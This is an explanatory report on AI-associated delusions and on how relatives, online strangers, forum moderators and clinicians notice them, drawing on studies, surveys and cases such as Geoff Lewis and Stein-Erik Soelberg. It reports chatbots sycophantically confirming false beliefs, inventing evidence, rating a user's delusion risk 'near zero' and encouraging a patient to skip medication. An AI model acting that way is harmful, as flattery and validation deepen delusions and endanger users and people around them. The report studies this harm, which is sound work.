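# How Friends, Relatives and Strangers Online Detect Harmful Conversations Between People and Chatbots

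## Why another person may notice what the user cannot

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude every week. Relatives, doctors and journalists have described users who, after weeks or months of conversation, became convinced of something false, such as that the program was alive or had revealed a mission to them. Some of these people lost jobs or marriages, and a few died. An AI-associated delusion is a fixed false belief that began, grew or strengthened during chatbot use. The person who holds it often cannot see that anything is wrong, so an early warning may have to come from a relative, a friend, a stranger who reads the person's posts or the company that runs the chatbot. It is much less clear how often any of them notices in time.

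### The beliefs and the dispute over their name

Psychiatry's two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence. ICD-11 adds that the belief must fall outside what is normal in the person's culture. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of US adults believed that AI systems are already conscious, so a friend saying this is not by itself a symptom.

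Au Yeung and colleagues find three main themes in the reported cases: a spiritual awakening or messianic mission, a conscious or godlike AI, and a romance in which the user believes that the chatbot returns their love. Claims of great discoveries also recur. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who used ChatGPT for his son's school assignment and, over three weeks, became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. Persecutory beliefs also appear, but less often than grandiose ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations, describes exchanges in which the chatbot treated technical glitches and coincidences of timing as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching the user.

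Newspapers call this "AI psychosis", and many clinicians have adopted the phrase, though neither diagnostic manual recognises it. Psychosis also includes hallucinations and disorganised thinking, which are seldom reported in published cases of chatbot users. The phrase also implies that AI caused the illness, which nobody has established. Au Yeung and colleagues add that existing diagnoses may already cover cases triggered by chatbot use, and that the label could bring stigma and hide harms other than psychosis. They also see reasons to use it, because doctors who have a name for the pattern are more likely to ask new patients about chatbots, and researchers need agreed criteria before they can count cases.

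Carlbring and Andersson (2025) argue in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that people with psychosis have long worked books, films and new machines into their delusions. Unlike a radio, however, a chatbot answers. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) suggest that delusions about a technology may be giving way to delusions that a person builds in conversation with it. They leave open whether this is a new mechanism or an old one made stronger. "AI-associated delusion" is a more modest term than "AI psychosis" because it leaves the cause open.

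### How a conversation turns into a spiral

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the facts. Much of it comes from training, when developers adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe.

Olisaeloka and colleagues propose a provisional account of how a chatbot can strengthen a user's false belief. A person begins with ordinary tasks, finds the chatbot useful and comes to trust it. The conversation moves on to personal or philosophical matters, more readily if the person is lonely or under strain. With little fear of being judged, the person tries out an odd idea. The chatbot agrees and may invent supporting details, because a language model produces plausible text whether or not it is true. The person returns with more conviction and a larger claim, and the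 next reply builds on that. As the person spends more hours chatting, they sleep less, read meaning into chance events and spend less time with anyone who might object. A delusional spiral is a long exchange of this kind, in which user and chatbot build on each other's statements and the user's false belief grows stronger.

Augustin and colleagues add that a chatbot's wording becomes more like the user's, that it can fit new material to the user's history, and that it never gets tired or irritated as a friend would. Their account is a hypothesis, and an illness already under way could also be driving the heavy use. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the user and the chatbot influence each other. Its statistical model of nineteen people's chat logs fitted much better when it allowed influence in both directions.

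It is tempting to suppose that only careless thinkers are at risk. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested that idea with a simulated user who starts undecided between a true and a false hypothesis and revises this belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Each round of conversation goes as follows:

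1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to the user's current confidence.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence about the question.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks, or makes up, whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated.
4. The user updates, taking the reply as honest.

Each piece of evidence has a probability of 3/5 under the hypothesis it favours and 2/5 under the other, so one reply shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. But the shifts multiply, so twelve more replies for the false hypothesis than against it raise its odds by a factor of about 130 (1.5 to the twelfth power) and take the user from 50% to more than 99% confidence in it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. In simulated conversations of 100 rounds, it almost never happened with an impartial chatbot,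 but it happened half the time with a chatbot that was sycophantic in every reply.

They then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate but did not remove the problem, because a chatbot can flatter by choosing which truths to report. Telling users about sycophancy also helped, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, informed users still spiralled more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became easier to spot and the rate fell.

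This is a simulation, and real users are not ideal reasoners. Its least realistic feature is probably that the user hears only from the chatbot. Another person could make a difference by bringing in evidence that the chatbot did not select.

### How often it happens

Nobody has measured how common AI-associated delusions are. Estimates usually start from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put the weekly total above 900 million but gave no new estimate of the share. If the share had not changed, the number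 would be about 630,000.

The estimate covers signs of illness from any cause, including in people who were unwell before they first used ChatGPT. It may miss someone who calmly sets out a delusion as a physics paper. OpenAI also warns in a footnote that useful detection means tolerating some false alarms. When a condition affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

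Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to analyze 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of the conversations, meaning that the chatbot's replies confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. In 0.048%, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Both figures are shares of conversations, not of people, and the larger one describes the chatbot's replies more than the user's condition.

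Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at one US medical centre from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms, 17 of whom were in their first psychotic episode. They say that their figure converges with OpenAI's, but the resemblance looks like a coincidence, since theirs is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of messages or of weekly users. The hospital count is also probably too low, because it includes only patients whose clinicians recorded their chatbot use.

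This kind of harm therefore seems rare for any one user but large in total. Its rarity makes it harder for families to deal with, because most people will never have seen a case before.

### Loss of insight, and who can see what

Loss of insight means being unable to recognise that one's own belief or state may be a symptom. It is common in acute delusional episodes, and it is close to what a delusion is, since the person experiences the belief as knowledge. The loss can be partial. Sharma and colleagues describe users who kept asking "am I crazy?" in the middle of elaborate stories of persecution, but these users asked the chatbot and took each reassurance as further proof. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

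A user's satisfaction also gives little warning. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher rate of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that waits for complaints will therefore miss users who like what they are hearing. Relatives may be better placed to notice a problem. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, a survey of 185 reports, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) found loss of insight much more often in accounts by other people than in those by the users themselves, though this may be partly because other people reported worse cases.

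Outside observers can notice only what reaches them. The company running the chatbot has the full text and the time of every message, but it does not see whether the user has stopped eating or left a job, and it may not be able to tell a delusion from a novel the user is writing. Privacy rules limit its view further. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, so they could not follow one person from week to week. Few people read the conversations, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

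Relatives know how the person used to talk and sleep, but they rarely see the chatbot conversations. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports the case of a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to an emergency department after a week of sleeplessness, confusion and bizarre behaviour. When they confiscated her phone, they found thousands of chatbot messages going back to three months before the visit. She also had a fever, and doctors looked for physical causes. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in treatment for psychosis whose parents noticed that he was becoming more secretive and avoidant while he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, though secrecy at that age has many possible explanations. Doctors can also be unaware of what the conversations contain. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of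 how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they told it.

Readers of public posts see only the parts of the conversation that the user chose to share. A stranger on a forum may recognise a pattern that a worried mother has never seen, especially after reading a dozen similar posts. But the stranger doesn't know what the user was like six months earlier, and usually can't contact anyone who does.

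### From noticing to helping

A person who notices a warning sign may still not help. The social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley described five steps that a witness must complete to help: notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility, know how to help, and act. They also described diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each witness to feel less obliged to act when others are present. In their best-known experiment, from 1968, students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought that they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought that four others were listening. Field evidence is more encouraging. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one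 bystander intervened in about nine out of ten.

A delusional spiral is harder to recognise than a street fight because it has no single moment of collapse, and in its early weeks it can look like a new hobby or a religious conversion. Each reader on a public forum can assume that someone closer to the writer is dealing with it, while the family may assume that the chatbot's company would have stepped in if the conversations were dangerous. People who do take responsibility may not know whom to call, and may fear losing the person's trust if they speak up.

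Two more conditions apply when the trouble starts in a private conversation. Something has to get out of the conversation before anyone can notice it, and the person has to accept the help. An invented example shows how the losses add up. None of its figures comes from data. Take 10,000 people in a delusional spiral:

| Step | Invented rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The user shares some of the material | 20% | 2,000 |
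| Someone who knows the user sees it | 80% | 1,600 |
| That person recognises a problem | 50% | 800 |
| That person acts | 40% | 320 |
| The user accepts the help | 30% | 96 |

About 1% of the cases in the example end in help, although no single step looks very unlikely to succeed. If every acquaintance saw the material, recognised the problem and acted, the result would rise only to 6%, because the user still decides what to share (20%) and whether to accept help (30%). The real figures could be much better or worse. The example follows only one route, and a relative may notice sleepless nights without reading any of the conversation. It also leaves out false alarms, in which a worried friend confronts someone who turns out to be well.

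## Cases in which the signs were posted in public

Some users post their chatbot conversations publicly on social media. Readers can then help without access to a private account, provided they recognise the problem and have some way to act on it. Two men who posted such conversations in 2025 left a fairly detailed record. Further evidence comes from people who asked strangers on Reddit for advice about a partner, forum moderators who kept receiving the same kind of post, and interviews with people who had come out of a spiral.

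### Geoff Lewis

Geoff Lewis is the managing partner of Bedrock, a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in OpenAI. On 15 July 2025 he posted a video on X in which he said a "non-governmental system" had chosen him as its first target and worked by making people look unstable to those around them. He said it had harmed more than 7,000 people and ended 12 lives. Joe Wilkins reported in *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis* (2025) that much of the video concerns "recursion". In computing, recursion means a procedure that calls itself, but Lewis used the word for something that the system suppresses, and said most people would not know what it meant.

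Two days later Lewis posted screenshots of his exchanges with ChatGPT. In one prompt he asked for a "logged containment entry" and told the chatbot to "exclude interpretive pathology", which can be read as an instruction not to treat the request as a symptom. ChatGPT answered with what looked like a page from a classified file, with an entry number, a blacked-out access level and a subject code-named "Mirrorthread". Lewis wrote in his caption that he had mapped the system over years and that ChatGPT had recognised the pattern over months.

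Other people in the technology industry noticed within days. Jason Calacanis and Alex Wilhelm discussed the video on their podcast, *This Week in Startups*. Calacanis said he could not tell whether it was performance art or an episode of illness, and that someone should get Lewis help. Wilhelm hoped the people around Lewis would do so. Max Spero, who runs an AI company, called it AI-induced psychosis, although he is not a clinician and the ethics of diagnosing a stranger are contested.

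Wilkins's second article, *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes*, collects replies from people who tried to help. Jordan Burgess, a software engineer, told Lewis that ChatGPT will write "semi-coherent gibberish" on request and suggested that he step away and spend time with people. Burgess also asked Lewis's friends to contact him directly, adding that he assumed Lewis had a wide network, which suggests that the two did not know each other. Hish Bouabdallah, another engineer, asked any friend or relative reading the thread to check on Lewis. These strangers recognised a possible emergency and sensibly tried to pass it to someone closer, but this worked only if a friend was reading.

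Know Your Meme's wiki entry *Geoff Lewis SCP Foundation Cyberpsychosis*, which its editors still mark as under review, gives some idea of how the audience responded.

| Post on X | Date (July 2025) | Views | Likes | Counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's video | 15 | over 3 million | 1,000 | a week |
| Lewis's ChatGPT screenshots | 17 | over 4 million | 1,000 | five days |
| Advice to Lewis from the investor Austen Allred | 17 | over 56,000 | 810 | five days |
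| Spero's comment | 17 | over 234,000 | 1,200 | five days |
| A joke about a story coming true | 19 | not given | over 29,000 | three days |

The joke got about 24 times as many likes as Spero's comment and about 36 times as many as Allred's advice. Most of the people who reacted in public seem to have treated the posts as entertainment. But likes are a poor measure of concern, and a worried friend would be more likely to call.

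Lewis rejected the concern in a post quoted in The Daily Dot's *I've never seen a mental illness accelerate so rapidly* (2025), writing, "The video wasn't a collapse. It was clarity". He added that people who could not control it had called it insanity, drugs or delusion, and that he had proof stored in several places but no plans to release it. The video had already listed "whispered concern" among the ways the system works, so a worried message from a colleague could have looked to him like more evidence. He did not answer Wilkins's request for comment, and the press coverage contains no later explanation from him. Bedrock's page *Geoff Lewis*, which gives figures for 2025, lists him as founder and managing partner. It is not publicly known whether a friend reached him in private or whether that made any difference.

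Lewis's posts were public and several outlets quoted the same words, so there is no real doubt about what he wrote. His beliefs, his health and ChatGPT's role are much less certain. By his own account, he had the idea years before ChatGPT confirmed it, so the chatbot may have elaborated a belief he already held. Nobody outside his circle ever ruled out Calacanis's other possibility, that the posts were a performance.

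### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Stein-Erik Soelberg was a 56-year-old former technology worker who lived with his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. In August 2025 he killed her and himself. The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025) draws on nearly 23 hours of videos he posted on Instagram and YouTube, 72 pages of police reports, and interviews with people who knew him.

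He first mentioned AI on Instagram in October 2024, in videos that compared different chatbots. Until then he had posted bodybuilding photographs and spiritual content. Within months the account was mostly videos in which he scrolled through his ChatGPT conversations. In July 2025 he uploaded more than 60 videos, most of them about what he called his awakening.

Much in the conversations might have alarmed a viewer. ChatGPT told him he was right to feel watched. It claimed to find symbols for his mother and a demon in a Chinese food receipt. When he said his mother and a friend of hers had tried to drug him through his car's air vents, it said it believed him. It advised him to disconnect a printer he shared with his mother and record her reaction. When he asked for an independent assessment of his mind, it put his risk of delusion at "near zero". More than three weeks before the deaths,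 he told the chatbot they would be together "in another life". *ChatGPT affirmed man's fears about his mum before murder-suicide, YouTube videos show* (The Star, 2025), based on a separate review of his YouTube videos, describes ChatGPT affirming his belief that he was a messianic link between God and digital consciousness.

No published account gives the number of people who watched the videos. The Journal doesn't give his follower count or mention any viewer who reported a video to Instagram or YouTube, called the police or wrote to the family. Perhaps hardly anyone saw the videos. Viewers may also have assumed that he was joking or that someone else was dealing with it, or they may have reported the videos without any effect. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and only the companies that own the two platforms have records that could show which is correct. His Instagram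 account was still online when Greenwich Free Press reported on the later lawsuit in *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man's Delusions* (2025).

People who met him in person saw many warning signs. Police files dating back to 2018 included suicide attempts and reports from numerous people that he was threatening to harm himself or others. The last report came in March 2025, when someone complained that he was screaming in public. Mike Schmitt, a friend from school, had tried to get him help. In December 2024 Soelberg told Schmitt that he had a connection to the divine. When Schmitt answered that he could not accept that, Soelberg ended the friendship. A neighbour's daughter saw Soelberg arguing with someone and warned her mother not to let him into the house. Adams told friends that she wanted her son to move out, and a week before her death she told one of them that things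 with him were "not good at all".

Acquaintances and the police had known for years that he was unwell, so his case is a poor example of a danger that only internet users could have seen. The videos also showed what he believed, in particular that his mother had become part of the plot. The people who knew him may never have watched the videos, and none of those interviewed is reported to have raised them with anyone.

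It is unclear how much a viewer could have learned from the videos at the time. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who reviewed the accounts for the Journal, found common psychotic themes in them, but he did so after the deaths. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. The Journal found that the chatbot suggested the emergency services when he said that someone had poisoned him, but this advice assumed the poisoning was real.

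Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. The complaint, as quoted by Fortune (2025), alleges that ChatGPT taught Soelberg to trust no one "except ChatGPT itself". It also alleges that OpenAI refused to hand over the complete chat logs. The public record of the conversations is large, but it contains only what Soelberg chose to film, and the Journal did not have the full logs either. Given his history before he used ChatGPT, the record also cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot.

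### Partners who asked strangers on Reddit

Someone other than the user can also make the signs public. In spring 2025, a 27-year-old teacher started a thread on Reddit's ChatGPT forum titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis". She wrote that her partner was convinced ChatGPT was giving him the answers to the universe. She had read his conversations and found that the chatbot addressed him as if he were the next messiah. Other users replied with similar stories about husbands, wives and relatives. In early May, Miles Klee interviewed her and several others for a *Rolling Stone* article, *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*, and national newspapers and broadcasters covered the subject in the following weeks.

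She had noticed the problem herself by living with him and reading his chats. The strangers helped by telling her that the same thing was happening in other homes. This may be the most useful thing families get from a public forum, and it does not require anyone to judge a stranger's health from a post.

The thread is weak evidence. The teacher spoke to Klee anonymously, and readers of the thread could not check her account or the replies. People with a frightening story had more reason to reply than people whose partner soon lost interest in ChatGPT. Readers of such threads also usually do not learn how things ended. But the threads do show that partners were describing the pattern in public months before OpenAI published any estimate of it.

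### Moderators who saw the same post many times

The Reddit forum r/accelerate is for people who want AI to advance quickly, and Latin Times describes it as a pro-AI alternative to more sceptical technology forums. Its moderators therefore had no obvious motive to exaggerate the harm. In spring 2025 they announced that they had been quietly banning people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, or had "created a god or become a god". 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* (2025) quotes a moderator who put the number at over 100, with an increase that month, and blamed chatbots that flatter unstable people.

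A ban protects the forum but does not help the person banned, and it may cut them off from some of the last readers who would have disagreed with them. Nobody followed up with the people r/accelerate banned. The figure of 100 is one anonymous moderator's count of people who fitted a description, and it could include role-players, trolls and people with an unusual religion. The moderators did not need to tell these groups apart, because they were deciding what belonged on the forum.

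LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, noticed the problem through the posts people submitted. In its policy on chatbot-written text, LessWrong says it was receiving more and more posts that looked wholly or partly machine-written, and it bars first-time writers from using any AI text in a submission. In mid-2025 one of its moderators, Raymond Arnold, wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an emergent, recursive process they said they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. Arnold asked for an article that might talk such people out of this belief.

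Members of the forum LessWrong wrote at least two guides to the signs. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* was for people who believed that their chatbot had become conscious, and *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025) was for people who believed that they had made a discovery with one. The second guide's argument is that many more people have been fooled than have found something real, so even someone who feels confident should run some checks first. This is kinder than a ban, and it gives the person something to do. But it depends on readers seeing that the description fits them, and someone who thinks that the chatbot merely tidied up their own idea can conclude that the guide is about other people.

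Neither forum's response involved anyone who knew the user, since a moderator usually has only a username and perhaps an email address.

### Why some users go public

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had experienced such a spiral. The interviews began in November 2025 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. Participants had often started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or long collaborations on a large theory or technical project. In these collaborations, the chatbot's praise sometimes led them to see it as an intellectual authority. The study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, lists the subjects, including quantum physics, cryptography, philosophy and conspiracy theories.

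Some of the nine then publicised work that they had done with the chatbot, contacted outsiders or tried to obtain patents. The poster's quotations suggest that they wanted recognition. One person said that the chatbot plays on a wish for "discovery and visibility and validation", and another quotation describes a shortcut to being remembered. People who believe they have made a discovery need an audience, unlike people in a private romance. If these accounts are typical, the spirals that strangers see will more often be about breakthroughs and missions, while those about love or a family secret will mostly stay hidden.

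Participants also described rejecting the concerns of people around them, including relatives. Someone who dismisses a sister's doubts may still write to an unknown physicist, because they believe the physicist could confirm their discovery. The physicist's reply could therefore carry unusual weight. But a physicist who sees a single strange message and knows nothing about the person who wrote it can easily leave it unanswered.

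Yang and colleagues recruited nine participants from an online community for people with experience of such spirals. All nine had come to see their own experience as a spiral, so the study leaves out anyone who was still in one, and the participants were explaining their motives in hindsight. By April 2026, the researchers had interviewed fifteen people in total. A sample this size can show that some users look for an audience, but not what share of them do.

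### What strangers recognised

Readers often noticed the vocabulary first. Lewis's posts used "recursion", "mirror" and "signal", words that Wilkins had seen repeatedly in messages that worried families had shown to Futurism. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *A Religion With No Church* that Adele Lopez, an AI researcher, found related words across thousands of conversations in which users described contact with a mystical force called the Spiral. Lopez named the pattern spiralism.

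Readers noticed that the screenshots Lewis posted resembled stories from the SCP Foundation, a website where volunteers write horror fiction in the form of secret reports on paranormal objects. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, explained that a language model that has read a lot of text in one style tends to continue in that style when a prompt resembles it. The SCP site holds more than 30 million words. Howard thought that Lewis happened to use words that triggered the style, ChatGPT replied with a convincing secret file, and the file led Lewis to ask for more. Howard had only the public posts to go on, but his account fits what is known about how these models work and explains why people who have never met produce such similar documents.

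If the odd words come from the model's training text, they are evidence only that someone has had a certain kind of conversation with a chatbot. A person writing horror fiction with ChatGPT for fun would get the same page, including the blacked-out access level.

Sudden grand claims were another sign, and their suddenness matters as much as their scale. To notice a sudden change, readers need something to compare the claim with. Lewis's peers knew how a venture capitalist normally posts, and a follower of Soelberg's account could have scrolled back to the bodybuilding photographs, but a moderator looking at a new user's first post has no earlier posts to check. Grand claims have also become weaker evidence of a harmful conversation since 2025, because AI systems have now contributed to real discoveries, so a stranger who announces one is less certain to be wrong.

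Readers also reacted to long passages of pasted chatbot text. LessWrong's moderators treated these as a sign of a poor submission, but they are not necessarily a sign of illness. Many people now post chatbot text because they write poorly in English or are in a hurry.

A single sign is weak evidence if few of the people posting are in a delusional spiral. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 out of 10,000 people posting about chatbots are in a spiral, and a sign appears in the posts of 80% of them and 2% of everyone else. The sign would appear in the posts of 8 people in a spiral and about 200 others, so a reader who assumed that everyone showing it was in a spiral would be right about 4% of the time. If the reader also looked for a second, independent sign with the same rates, about 6 people in a spiral and 4 others would show both, and the reader would be right about 60% of the time. Real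 signs are not independent, however. One pasted ChatGPT reply can contain both the strange vocabulary and the grand claim, so finding both is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. A change in how the person lives, such as lost sleep or a resignation, would be better corroboration because it does not come from the chatbot's text.

### Cases that leave no story

Lewis's posts became news because he was a well-known investor in the company whose product he was using, and Soelberg's because two people died. Both cases were recorded because of these unusual circumstances, and there is no list of ordinary cases to compare them with. Wilson Hobbs, an engineer who commented on Lewis's posts, asked readers to imagine the thousands of people in similar trouble who are not high profile.

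Many spirals never appear in public while they last. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the million-word exchange between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who became known to the public only after his spiral had ended. Someone who believes that enemies are reading their messages has a good reason to post nothing. Even if all of the submissions that Arnold described came from people in a spiral, which is unlikely, LessWrong would have seen at most about 140 such people a week, compared with OpenAI's estimate of some 560,000 users a week for psychosis or mania.

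Other public posts go unread. Brinsa reports that many of the spiralist accounts drew little or no engagement, although their owners were trying to spread a message and some built newsletters and communities around it. Such an account has no bystanders who saw the signs and failed to help. It differs from Lewis's mainly in the size of its audience, but a study of cases that made the news would leave it out.

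False alarms are just as hard to count. When readers mistake fiction, a joke or a sincere religious post for a sign of illness, the writer may get unpleasant messages or lose an account, but no reporter follows up to confirm that they were well. The 100 or so people banned from r/accelerate could include many such mistakes or very few. To find out, someone would have to check how the writers of flagged posts were doing, along with the writers of comparable posts that strangers had passed over. For now, the public cases show that strangers sometimes recognise a problem, but not how often.

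## What relatives, friends and clinicians report

Relatives and friends, unlike strangers who read public posts, see the person day to day. The largest body of evidence on what they notice is the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed at King's College London. Psychiatrists have also published a few case reports, and two research teams have searched hospital records for mentions of chatbots.

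### The survey of 185 accounts

People submitted the accounts between August 2025 and February 2026 through a form on the website of the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbot conversations and for their families. After removing duplicates and responses with too little information, the researchers had 95 accounts from people describing their own experience and 90 from people describing someone they knew.

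Parents, siblings and children wrote 40 of the second-hand accounts, partners wrote 27, and friends wrote only 8. Former partners, in-laws and others wrote the other 15. Friends may notice less than family does, or they may notice but not look for a support group. The form may also have discouraged friends slightly, because it listed parent, sibling and romantic partner as options but friends had to choose "other".

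A pair of raters with clinical experience read each account and marked each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. Morrin settled their disagreements. On delusions, the raters agreed in 70.8% of accounts. Two people ticking boxes at random would also agree some of the time, so the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

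kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The raters at first disagreed about delusions in about 54 of the 185 accounts. Their kappa was 0.52, roughly halfway between agreement no better than chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 39% of the accounts. After Morrin ruled on the disagreements, 102 accounts counted as clearly describing a delusion. Many accounts were brief and did not say how firmly the person held the belief.

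The table gives the share of accounts in which the raters marked each feature as present. The last column shows whether the subject appeared on the form for relatives and friends.

| Feature | Second-hand (90) | First-hand (95) | On the form for relatives and friends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 84.4% | 30.5% | Yes, in two places |
| Loss of insight | 60.0% | 22.1% | No |
| Relationship breakdown | 47.8% | 18.9% | Only as "divorce" |
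| Belief that the AI is conscious | 45.6% | 16.8% | Yes |
| Intensive use | 31.1% | 14.7% | No |
| Hospital admission | 22.2% | 20.0% | Yes |
| Loss of sleep | 12.2% | 18.9% | No |
| Compulsive use | 4.4% | 21.1% | Only as "addictions" |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 1.1% | 21.1% | No |

### What each side seems to see

Relatives and friends wrote more about withdrawal, broken relationships and long hours of use, all of which other people can see. Users wrote more about the conversation and their own struggle with it. The raters marked use as intensive if it filled most waking hours, or if the person repeatedly had sessions that lasted eight hours or more or ran overnight. They found intensive use about twice as often in second-hand accounts. They marked use as compulsive if the person had lost control of it and either put the chatbot before other activities or carried on despite known harm.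 Compulsive use appeared almost five times as often in users' own accounts, perhaps because relatives and friends don't always know when someone has tried to stop.

Twenty users, but only one relative or friend, described a chatbot encouraging harm. Users were also more likely than relatives and friends to report that the chatbot had confirmed their beliefs (37.9% against 25.6%), even though raters found delusions in a smaller share of users' accounts (48.4% against 62.2%). This would make sense if relatives usually hear the belief without having read the chatbot replies that reinforced it.

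However, the forms could have produced much of this pattern. Relatives and friends had to say whether the person had described the AI as conscious, alive or a real person, and whether the person had become isolated. "Isolation" was also one of the harms they could tick. No question covered what the chatbot wrote or why the person used it, so the 1.1% figure for encouraging harm may mean mainly that few people thought to mention it. For users, the researchers also recorded whether the chatbot had claimed to be conscious (29.5%) or to have a special connection with them (21.1%). They have no such figures for the second-hand accounts, which suggests that the two forms had different questions about what the chatbot wrote.

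An earlier psychiatric diagnosis came up in 54.7% of first-hand accounts, compared with 8.9% of second-hand ones. Relatives surely knew of more diagnoses than that, but their form did not ask about them. The low figure for lost sleep may have a similar explanation, since relatives also had to mention it unprompted.

Loss of insight is harder to explain this way, because relatives and friends brought it up without being asked about it specifically. But a user who still believes in the mission has little reason to report it to a support group as a harm. The first-hand accounts therefore come mostly from people who have already begun to doubt, which alone would lower their figure for loss of insight.

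The two sets of accounts also describe different groups of people. The median age was 38 in the second-hand accounts and 30 in the first-hand ones, and 12 of the 13 minors in the survey wrote about themselves. Thirteen users, but only two relatives or friends, wrote about Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. Because the support group removed identifying details before passing on the accounts, the researchers had no practical way to match a user's account with a relative's.

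Relatives may have written about worse cases too, although the figures are mixed. Hospital admission was about equally common in first-hand and second-hand accounts, and each set included eight involuntary admissions. But all 11 divorces and all five losses of child custody appear in second-hand accounts, as do four deaths by suicide, which only other people could have reported.

The biggest gap in the evidence on detection is that relatives who noticed nothing had nothing to send in, so the 90 second-hand accounts cannot show how often families notice. The form also did not ask when the writer first became worried. A mother who was alarmed in the first week would have filled in the same boxes as one who learned of the problem when the police called. A better study would ask each user and a relative of that user the same questions, and would ask both for dates.

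### Who noticed in the clinical cases

Psychiatrists' case reports sometimes give dates. They cover only people who reached medical care, and doctors tend to write up striking cases, so the reports cannot show what usually happens. In most of them, relatives noticed a change in sleep, speech or temper and learned only later, if at all, what the chatbot had been writing.

The parents of the 13-year-old girl described by Aquilina took her to hospital after a week, a fairly quick response to an acute illness, but the messages on her phone went back three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings and, when she asked about past lives, had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said that she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to it. The conversations began with factual searches and turned emotional over time, so her parents had not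 necessarily missed three months of delusion. It is also unclear whether finding the messages sooner would have prevented the episode. Her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder and listed a probable viral illness, energy drinks, bullying and a family history of mood disorder among the other factors.

The parents of the 19-year-old in the report by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas were already watching him closely because they were helping with his medication. Six weeks into treatment, when he had improved little, they told the clinic he was being secretive, but they do not seem to have known what he was discussing with the chatbot. Someone at the clinic followed up this vague remark, and a peer-support worker who had won his trust found out that he talked for several hours a day to a chatbot he called Noah. It agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The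 clinic then moved him to a long-acting injection, so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take a pill, and his conviction weakened over about three months.

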